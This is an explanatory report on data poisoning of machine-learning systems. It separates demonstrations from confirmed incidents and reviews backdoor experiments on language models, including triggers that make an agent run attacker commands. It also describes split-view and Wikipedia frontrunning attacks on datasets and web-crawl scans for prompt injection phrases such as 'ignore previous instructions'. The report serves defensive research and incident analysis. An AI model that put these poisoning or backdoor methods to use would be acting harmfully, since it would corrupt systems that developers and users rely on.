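# Real-World Data Poisoning of Machine-Learning Systems: What Has Been Documented, and How to Collect Evidence on AI Security Incidents

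## What data poisoning is and what would count as a documented case

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters examples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

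The research literature has since grown enormously, with Vassilev and colleagues counting more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to mid-2024 on all kinds of attacks against machine learning. Reports of attacks on systems in ordinary use are much scarcer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, found relatively few documented incidents across AI security as a whole. The number of poisoning incidents depends a good deal on how one defines "poisoning" and "incident".

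### How a model learns, and who can reach its data

A machine-learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model examples, compares the model's output with the desired answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For an image classifier, the desired answer is a label that somebody gave the picture, such as "stop sign". For a language model, it is usually the next word of a text. When the results are good enough, the developer deploys the model, or puts it into use. Nothing in the basic training procedure checks whether an example is true or honestly labelled, so false examples affect the parameters just as true ones do.

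Much of this data comes from people the developer doesn't know. Large language models need so much text that developers scrape it from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). That is too much for anyone to read, and anyone could add to it by publishing a web page. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so the developer gets whatever is at those addresses on the day of the download.

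Users also supply training data. A spam filter may update itself whenever somebody presses "not spam", and some chatbots have learned from their conversations. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, has a diagram of a typical AI system that includes a path from users' inputs back into the training data. Developers also recruit people, often in large numbers, to write sample answers and rank a chatbot's replies, and a contributor can submit dishonest work.

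Poisoning can also enter through datasets and models obtained from others. Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most download a dataset or a trained model, and adapt the model with further training, called fine-tuning. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security analysis, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove malicious behaviour from a model, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such behaviour survived both fine-tuning and extra safety training.

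### Three kinds of poisoning in a toy spam filter

Suppose a spam filter is trained on 200 messages, 100 spam and 100 legitimate. For each word, it calculates the share of messages containing that word that were spam. It then scores a new message by averaging the shares of its words that appeared in the training data, and blocks the message if the average is above 50%. In the clean data, "prize" appears in 40 spam messages and 2 legitimate ones, so its share is 40/42, or 95%. "Meeting" appears in 5 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones, so its share is 10%.

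An attacker who wants to send prize scams might get 25 of those 40 spam messages relabelled as legitimate, say by opening accounts and pressing "not spam". That leaves 15 messages containing "prize" labelled as spam and 27 labelled as legitimate, so the word's spam share drops to 36% and the filter lets the scam through. This is called targeted poisoning because the attacker wants the filter to make particular mistakes and would prefer it to work normally otherwise. Changing only the labels, as in this example, is called label flipping.

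An attacker who wants to make the filter useless might instead send 100 new spam messages full of "meeting" and other office words. The messages are correctly labeled as spam, but "meeting" has now appeared in 105 spam messages (70%) and 45 legitimate ones, so the filter begins to block colleagues' mail. If this happens with enough ordinary words, people switch the filter off. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning because it makes the system unusable. The 2008 attack on spam filters worked in much the same way.

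The remaining kind is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Here the attacker plants 30 innocent-looking messages, labelled legitimate, that all contain the invented word "zorbix", so the word's spam share is zero. A message whose known words are "prize" and "zorbix" then scores 48%, the average of the two words' spam shares, and gets through. A prize message without the trigger still scores 95%.

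| Training data | Word | In spam | In legitimate mail | Spam share | A message with only this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | prize | 40 | 2 | 95% | blocked |
| Clean | meeting | 5 | 45 | 10% | delivered |
| 25 labels flipped | prize | 15 | 27 | 36% | delivered |
| 100 stuffed spam messages added | meeting | 105 | 45 | 70% | blocked |
| 30 trigger messages added | zorbix | 0 | 30 | 0% | delivered |

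Real models use far more information than word counts, and the trigger can take many forms. Researchers have used small patches added to pictures as triggers for image classifiers, and physical objects such as sunglasses as triggers for face recognition.

The difference between the three matters when looking for real cases. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard accuracy measures usually reveal availability poisoning because they fall so far. A backdoor can leave those measures almost unchanged, and the attacker must later get the trigger into the model's input to activate it. Until then, a backdoored system in daily use may appear to work normally, so a lack of complaints is weaker evidence against backdoors than against availability poisoning.

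### Other attacks that go by the same name

Several attacks lead to headlines like those about data poisoning but do not alter the training data. In evasion, an attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and crafts an input that it misjudges, such as a spam email that spells "prize" as "pr1ze" to get past the filter. Prompt injection is specific to language models, which receive their instructions and the text they process through the same channel. If a web page contains a hidden sentence telling the model to forward the user's files, the model may treat it as a command.

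Retrieval poisoning is the attack most easily confused with data poisoning. Many chatbots consult a search engine, a company's documents or their own saved notes before they answer, and an attacker can plant false material in these sources. The model then repeats it, but its parameters have not changed, and deleting the planted material may be enough to fix the problem. AISI Japan added this attack to its catalogue in April 2026 as "knowledge poisoning", separate from data poisoning. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly distinguish poisoned external data, which affects an AI agent while it works through a multi-step task, from classical data poisoning, which happens during training.

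In model tampering, by contrast, someone changes the model without using its data, by editing the parameters directly or altering the training program. Vassilev and colleagues and AISI Japan both call this "model poisoning". It can produce the same backdoor as poisoned data, but the evidence is in access logs and file histories rather than in the dataset.

An incident from June 2026 shows how retrieval poisoning can be confused with the poisoning of training data. AI-generated answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributed the error partly to the system combining sources badly and partly to Reddit users who invent stories for AI models to pick up. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*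 (2026) presented it as a case of groups "poisoning" language models. However, the answers were assembled from search results, so they don't show that the rabies story had entered a model's training data. Showing that would require getting the same answer from the same model with its search tool switched off. Based on what the two articles describe, this was retrieval poisoning, and it apparently worked well.

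### From weakness to incident

Even when an attack is data poisoning, "it has been done" can mean several things. The weakest is that a vulnerability exists. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a scheme for reporting AI security incidents, follows an international security standard in defining a vulnerability as, roughly, a weakness that someone could exploit to cause an incident. By that definition, any model that trains on unvetted public data probably has one. The scheme records vulnerabilities and incidents separately and links them, because one vulnerability may lead to many incidents and one incident may depend on several vulnerabilities.

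The meaning of "vulnerability" is not fully settled. Tuovinen and Halunen, in the 2024 conference paper *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, give the example of a user who talks a chatbot out of its safety rules. Some people would call that a vulnerability, while others would say that a general-purpose system can by nature be misused and that the rules were only an arbitrary limit added on top.

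In a demonstration, researchers carry out an attack without hostile intent, to show that it works. Demonstrations can involve real products. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers evading Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, and add that neither demonstration led to attacks in the wild. Both cases were evasion, but the distinction between a demonstration and an attack in the wild applies equally to poisoning. Tuovinen and Halunen complain, with some justice, that media coverage of such findings tends to focus on the worst case and neglect the harm that has actually occurred.

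An attempt involves a real adversary, but nobody has shown that it changed a deployed model. Security vocabulary tends not to separate attempts from successes. The standard that Pustozerova and colleagues follow defines an "attack" as an attempt to damage, steal or misuse something, so an attack need not succeed. A database of recorded attacks can therefore contain many that failed or whose outcome is unknown.

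### Two ways of defining an incident

For what lies beyond an attempt, two existing definitions are especially useful, because they are strict about different things.

Tuovinen and Halunen wanted to know how much damage the exploitation of AI vulnerabilities had done, so they set four criteria for accepting entries from public databases. A reliable report must describe a real event, which excludes hypothetical scenarios and unconfirmed allegations ("incident"). Somebody must have deliberately exploited a weakness, which excludes systems that fail by themselves ("intrusion"). There must be demonstrable harm in the real world ("impact"). The weakness must lie in an AI component, not in the conventional software around it ("intelligence"). Only six incidents met all four criteria, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for which they counted Twitter users' exposure to hate speech as the harm.

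Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event, or series of events, that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. The harm must be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Poisoning normally damages integrity, which here means accuracy and completeness.

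Read literally, this definition does not require an attacker, so it seems to cover a hospital model that gives a dangerous answer because of a clerical error in its training data. The definition is evidently not meant to include such accidents, because the reporting form has a field for the attacker's intent, which Bieringer and colleagues say is there to ensure that the case is a security incident. But anyone who applies the definition without the form will collect accidents along with attacks.

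The fourth of Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria causes a different problem because a strict reading would exclude some attacks whose harm came entirely through what the model learned. For example, if an intruder used a stolen password to get into a company's servers and relabel its training data, the case would not count because the exploited weakness was a password. Bieringer and colleagues avoid this by defining incidents for the whole AI system and asking separately whether the attack targeted the model alone.

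### Has it happened?

Vassilev and colleagues list documented cases of real poisoning attacks on early chatbots, spam filters and malware classification services. In one case, senders aimed millions of emails at Gmail's spam filter in order to poison it. This describes what the senders were trying to do, but not whether the filter's classifications changed. Someone who requires proof of that change will count fewer cases than Vassilev and colleagues do.

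Bieringer and colleagues require harm in their own definition, but they apply a looser standard in their introduction. There they include the poisoning of large language models among reports that attacks can affect real-world systems. The paper they cite for this, by Nicholas Carlini and others, is a demonstration that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical, rather than a report of harm. The field is also not close to a common standard. Some proposals would count near misses as well as harm, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still lists a taxonomy of AI security incidents and a framework for reporting near misses among the projects to be done.

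From here on, "confirmed incident" means a case with evidence that someone committed a hostile act, that the resulting data entered training, and that this data affected a deployed model. A planted file in a dataset and a misbehaving model are not a confirmed incident without evidence connecting them.

"Hostile" describes what the act is meant to do to the model, whether or not the person was right to do it. Tuovinen and Halunen discuss Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to spoil image generators trained on them without permission. An artist may have a good moral case for using it, and perhaps a legal one, but using it is still deliberate poisoning.

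Harm goes in a separate column. A backdoor in a deployed model is a serious finding even if nobody ever uses it, and a definition that required harm would leave it out. People also disagree about harm more than about other facts. When three of the researchers who developed the Bieringer scheme tried it on five existing incidents, they disagreed most about how to classify the harm, partly because two of them knew much less about the subject than the third.

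Six invented cases show what difference the choice makes.

| Case | Four criteria | Harm-based definition | Three-part test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers poison their own copy of a model | No: no adversary, no harm | No: no harm | No: a demonstration |
| Activists publish false pages for web scrapers; nobody knows whether any model trained on them | No: no harm shown | No: no harm shown | No: an attempt |
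| A company traces a backdoor in its deployed model to poisoned data before anyone has used it | No: no harm | No: integrity affected, but no harm | Yes, without harm |
| An intruder with a stolen password relabels training data, and the deployed model approves fraudulent payments | Doubtful: the weakness was a password | Yes | Yes, with harm |
| A careless labeller spoils medical data, and the model's advice injures a patient | No: nobody did it deliberately | Yes by the wording, though the form would show no attacker | No: an accident |
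| A planted web page reaches an AI search answer, and a reader loses money | Probably yes | Yes | No: nothing entered training |

The three-part test is strict and will misclassify some genuine cases. Outsiders can often document the hostile act, and sometimes the model's strange behaviour, but usually only the developer has a record of what went into training, and developers seldom publish it. Without that record, a successful poisoning will be classified as an attempt. Calling a case an attempt therefore means only that nobody has shown an effect; there may still have been one.

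## Experiments that show poisoning can work

Researchers who tested poisoning on language models used to give the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models need more text, so the attacker would have to plant more documents as models grew. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tried. An attacker therefore might not need to plant more documents to poison a larger model.

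### The same 250 documents for small and large models

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Models normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio earlier research had found to be optimal, but the team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

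They planted a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when it sees a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team tested the trained models on ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means, roughly, that each token was as hard to guess as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

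A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would have taken about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

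The team also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In a related test, a poisoned copy of this model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks, so routine testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

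Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They taught Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For these GPT-3.5 runs they fitted a formula:

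success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, if n grew from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker could make up for it with about five more poisoned examples. The team warns that other formulas might fit the same results, so this one describes their data but may not hold in general.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) had already found, in tests of 24 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), that larger models were more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. The models had 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues tested poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, only in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their work doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for a model many times larger. Anthropic's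 own summary limits the result to simple backdoors and "low-stakes behaviors".

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Developers normally put a pretrained model through post-training before releasing it as a chatbot, to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack.

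They did run a smaller test on the models that switched to German, fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred such examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model lost the behaviour almost completely. However, the examples directly countered the behaviour the team had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not have examples that fit so well.

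Earlier research gives no clear answer either. In one study cited by Souly and colleagues, backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived post-training, but backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Another group found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but these researchers had planted them after pretraining.

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) included the missing step. Zhang trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent ran a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the attack worked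 about 92% of the time on the largest model, and it worked better as models got bigger.

So a backdoor from pretraining can survive post-training, at least in models of this size. But the impressive figure depends on the 0.1% share that Souly and colleagues considered unrealistic for large models. Zhang also tried much smaller shares, and the success rate was still above zero at 0.0005%. If the largest model were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, like those in the 2025 study, 0.1% would be 80 million tokens and 0.0005% would be 400,000, about as much poison as the 250 documents contained. A backdoor that works only occasionally might be useful for attacking thousands of users, but it would be of little use against one particular target.

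Poison introduced during post-training has to survive less further training. Minnich and colleagues warn about poisoning at this stage in the development of coding agents.

### Medical misinformation

Gibberish is easy for researchers to measure, but few attackers would want it. Alber, Mankowski, Segev and colleagues tested a more realistic threat in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of text for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

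A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers and no change in scores on standard language benchmarks. The increase is small beside Zhang's 92%, but the medical attack was of a different kind, targeted poisoning without a backdoor, so a patient could get a wrong answer without anyone supplying a trigger. It also poisoned a larger share of the training data than Souly and colleagues did for the largest model in their 250-document study. That model was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which 0.001% would be 2.6 million, about six times what they planted.

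Replacing tokens in one's own copy of a dataset is much easier than planting text in someone else's. According to the supplement to Alber and colleagues' study, most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts, which are collections of biomedical research. An outsider would have more trouble planting a false article there than on an ordinary website, and anything planted on a website would have to compete with all that research.

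The same study tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so about one warning in five was false. The check doesn't require anyone to find the poison, and a hospital could use it whether the errors came from an attacker or from ordinary bad data.

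### An hour and less than $100

In July 2026 the cybersecurity specialist Katie Paxton-Fear showed that someone who controls a model's training can quickly and cheaply make it write insecure code. The fullest account is a Russian news report, *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026). Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when she told it to return to the original. She then trained it on ten examples of a more harmful behaviour. The model began to write code with a weakness that could let an outsider execute commands on the machine running it. It did this even for new requests and in subject areas that the examples had not covered. The experiment took about an hour and cost less than $100.

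Antipov calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger. If the model wrote vulnerable code without one, this was targeted poisoning as this report defines it, and a careful reviewer would be more likely to notice it than a backdoor. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than small ones, which agrees with the 2024 study of 24 models.

Her ten examples are not comparable with the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 needed, so the lower number does not show that poisoning has become easier. Whoever runs the training also chooses settings that affect how many examples are needed, and someone who slips examples into another person's dataset has no such control. One of these settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the parameters. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples they needed fell from 90 to 20.

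Other specialists have built models that do have a trigger. Antipov describes one, built by David Kaplan of the company Origin, that secretly emails out data when it works on drug-development tasks. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a small add-on to the parameters to put a hidden behaviour into five open-weight models of different designs. The models behaved normally until they were given the right kind of code. In all these tests the experimenter already had the model, whereas a criminal would still have to persuade other people to use the altered copy.

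### What the researchers had to begin with

Each experiment starts partway through an attack, because the researchers gave themselves things that an outsider would have to obtain.

| Experiment | What the researchers had | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Control of the training data, with no filter to beat | A way to get about 250 documents collected and past the filters; survival through post-training |
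| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Control of the fine-tuning data | A job as a contributor, or other access to the data; survival through any further training |
| Zhang | Control of the pretraining data and a known post-training process | A way to plant up to 0.1% of a huge dataset; survival through a process the attacker can't see |
| Alber and colleagues | A copy of The Pile in which they could replace text | A place in the sources that developers collect; success against filters and later training |
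| Paxton-Fear | The model, the examples and control of the training run | Users for the altered model, or access to somebody else's fine-tuning data |

Getting material into public data may be the easiest of these steps. Nicholas Carlini and others have shown practical ways to do it, and a few hundred web pages are cheap to publish. The effect of filtering is harder to judge. If one page in ten got through at random, an attacker would need to publish about 2,500 pages to get 250 into the training set. But pages that share a trigger and a run of nonsense look alike, so a filter that catches one may catch nearly all of them.

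Subtler poison might be more effective. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack through fine-tuning data that defeated dataset-level defences the researchers call unrealistically strong. The attack is a variant of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from harmless-looking text, such as strings of numbers. A developer who screens training data for harmful content would have little reason to remove such text.

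Researchers can also test several doses. Souly and colleagues tried 250 and 500 documents as well as 100, which failed. Someone poisoning a company's next model has to guess the right dose and can't find out whether it worked until the model is released. For these reasons, a laboratory success rate is not the chance that an attack on a real company would succeed. A real attack is still possible, though, and a patient attacker could plant far more documents than the minimum.

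### How demonstrations become incidents

Readers can mistake a demonstration for an incident when a writer uses it as an example of attacks in general. *Data poisoning*, an entry in IBM's catalogue of AI risks, gives as its example a research finding that people with few resources could add malicious data to web pages that developers commonly collect. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, introduces "the rise of data poisoning attacks" and soon turns to the 250-document study. That study measured how much poison an attack needs, not how often attacks happen. Other journalists have kept the distinction clear. Priyadarshini (2026), for example, used the word "experiment" in the headline about Paxton-Fear's test, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

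The problem has larger consequences in *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for policymakers and engineers from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. Hershkovitz writes that a diverse set of actors has "already produced real-world data poisoning incidents" and presents four cases, but two of them were research. In the other two, the chatbot Tay and the pro-Russian Pravda network, people acted against systems or sources in ordinary use.

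One of the research cases Hershkovitz describes is the work by Carlini and others on Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION. Hershkovitz correctly reports that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich "demonstrated" attacks that exploit the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots and expired web addresses in dataset lists. But Hershkovitz also attributes the cases to "technically sophisticated adversaries" when introducing them, and refers to "contaminated training sources" when discussing their impact. Hershkovitz identifies no model that anyone poisoned in this way.

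The other is a 2018 study by Jagielski and others on the dosing of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much can cause fatal bleeding, and too little can allow a clot to form. The researchers used patient records from an international consortium and a linear regression, a simple model that predicts a dose by multiplying each of a patient's characteristics by a weight and adding up the results. They then searched for the false records that would do the most damage if added to the data. In outline, such a search repeatedly works out which weights the model would learn from the whole dataset, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the false records to increase that error.

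According to Hershkovitz, the attack changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%, and those of 10% of patients by 358.89%. A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so the 358.89% changes must be increases, to about 4.6 times the original dose. A patient on 5 milligrams a day would get 23. A doctor or pharmacist would probably question that, and a routine accuracy check should reveal errors of this size. The researchers also had the dataset and knew what kind of model they were attacking. A real attacker would need to get false records into a clinical dataset, and a hospital would then have to rely on the model.

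Hershkovitz labels the warfarin case a "research demonstration" and says that it shows what could "theoretically" happen, but lists it under a heading about real-world case studies. The summary at the front says that "small, targeted changes" to the data were enough, but the case description does not give the proportion of records that the researchers poisoned. Someone who reads only the summary could easily think that four attacks had taken place.

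The primer claims more broadly that poisoning is "no longer a theoretical vulnerability but an operational threat", and gives several reasons besides the four cases. Governments and companies depend on data that they do not control. An attacker may be able to poison a model without breaking into anything, by leaving false material where developers will collect it. States, criminals, insiders and activists all have plausible ways to do this at low cost. People were manipulating Wikipedia and search rankings long before language models existed. Defenders may never notice, because a backdoor can lie dormant until a crisis and many detection methods do little better than chance when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. Hershkovitz concludes that agencies should assume some poisoning will occur and prepare to work with systems they cannot fully trust.

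If "operational" means that capable people could mount an attack with the means they have now, the experiments support the claim reasonably well, apart from the gaps in the table above. But Hershkovitz also says that a diverse set of actors is already carrying out the threat. The Wikipedia and warfarin studies are not evidence for that claim, which leaves Tay and Pravda. The primer's broad definition of poisoning makes the claim easier to support, because it includes the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories", so a false Wikipedia edit can count as poisoning even if no model trains on it. Hostile acts of that kind are fairly common, but they are only attempts until somebody shows an effect on a model.

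The point about detection is the hardest to answer. If defenders would usually miss a successful attack, a short list of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are either rare or common, because it leaves out the attacks nobody detected. In *Warning*, Nover reported on other research into poisoning through Wikipedia, and those researchers described the concern as "mostly hypothetical at this point". Hershkovitz's argument is reason enough for an agency to prepare for poisoning, but finding out whether it has already happened requires looking for poison in the datasets and models that people use.

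## Searches for traces of poisoning in real datasets and models

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an outsider could spend as little as $60 to poison part of an image dataset published as a list of web addresses. They then checked two datasets for evidence that someone had already done this and found none. Few other researchers have both invented new attacks and looked for real ones.

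### How a dataset can change after publication

LAION-400M, one of the datasets in the study, lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures. Publishers of such lists leave out the pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Developers may download the pictures years later.

By the time someone downloads the images in a dataset, some of the websites hosting them have gone. People lease domain names, so when somebody stops paying, anyone else can take over the name and put a new picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who downloads it see different things at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

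To test whether this would be enough, the team replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of the tests. A second version of the attack, which aimed to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. That is forty times as many as the team used in the training test. The compilers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect its list of pictures, so on the day the dataset came out, 0.1% of the pictures were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

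Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so the team measured how many still did. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded about 15 million requests a month. Many came from web crawlers and other visitors that weren't downloading the datasets. The team therefore counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's pictures on their domains, including some from each of the six, and if at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. Even by this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server answered every request with a "not found" error, so nobody received poisoned data. An attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned any of these downloads, though some may never have been used to train a model.

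The team's other attack, frontrunning, applies to datasets that copy a changing source at set times. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, whose editors often remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would seldom get into training data. But Wikipedia produced the snapshots in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when the snapshot would reach an article, usually to within half an hour, and edit the article just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the false version even if editors soon repaired the live page.

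Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that false edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could have got into a snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They doubt that anyone could reach such rates in practice, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. An attacker targeting only a few articles would have less trouble with those limits.

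### The search for past attacks

Split-view poisoning had been possible for years before anyone described it, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now supplied different images, using public registration records to find when each domain was last bought. Either change often has an innocent cause, but an attacker who bought a domain to poison the dataset would produce both.

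Deciding whether a picture had changed was harder, and the team had two ways to do it. The first was to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. In practice, any alteration to a file changes its hash, so this method catches every change, but it also flags pictures that websites have merely resized. The second was to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which an image model represents what a picture shows. Resizing hardly affects embeddings, but a careful attacker might alter a picture in a way that hardly affects them either.

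The team had the original files for CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures released in 2018, and checked every domain with more than ten pictures. When they compared the pictures by similarity, only one domain fitted the pattern. It belonged to a domain squatter, someone who buys lapsed names for profit, and returned an advertisement for every picture requested. Anyone who downloaded CC3M after the purchase would have received advertisements with the wrong captions, so the mechanism had worked, but there was no sign that the squatter was targeting models. The hash comparison added two more domains. Both still had the same owner, who had only let the registration lapse, and both websites had saved their pictures in a new format.

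The team had no original files for LAION-400M, so they compared embeddings from its release in November 2021 with the pictures they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million pictures had changed, on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. That was too many to investigate, so the team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures. Many still belonged to their original owners or were up for sale, and none looked malicious.

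By a rough calculation, this sample could easily have missed an attack. The changed pictures average about 44 per domain, so an attacker who wanted 1,000 of them would have needed about 23 average domains. A random sample of 3,000 domains out of 4.2 million would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of them. The team had checked the 700 domains with the most changes, so the real search had a better chance of catching an attacker who wanted the most pictures for the least money, because the cheapest approach is to buy domains that host many pictures. An attacker who chose domains for their captions, or deliberately spread the purchases around, would probably have escaped detection.

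The search also looked only at domains that had changed owners, so it would have missed pictures swapped by a website's original owner or by a hacker who broke into the site. It would also have missed pictures that were already poisoned when the compilers found them, because those would not have changed. In LAION-400M, an attacker could also have supplied poison between two of the team's downloads and then restored the originals. The search covered only two image datasets, so it provides no evidence about frontrunning on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, which fairly describes what they found.

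Later searches should be easier, because the publishers of six datasets responded to the study by adding hashes of the pictures. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download program. But 1.8 million of the 2.9 million CC3M pictures still online in 2023 no longer matched their original hashes, so a developer who rejected every mismatch would lose most of the dataset to guard against an attack that nobody has seen.

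### Hostile text in web crawls

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data, is the obvious place to look for poisoned text. The largest searches of it have been for prompt injection, which is easier to recognise than poisoning because the hostile text has to contain an instruction.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After checking, 12,075 real instructions remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These came from only 285 hosts, and the site's own operator had put them there in four cases out of five.

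Two other search services raised the total to 15,387. Most of the instructions were meant to disrupt any program reading the page, usually by making it produce nonsense. Thousands of others were defensive, telling AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or asking any AI reader to reveal itself by including a certain word in its reply. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. When the team had 13 models summarise such pages, the models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and much less often when they received the page with its structure intact.

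Google ran a similar scan, using phrase matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. It mainly found pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI systems away. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the attacks remained crude. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so neither team could see much of that content.

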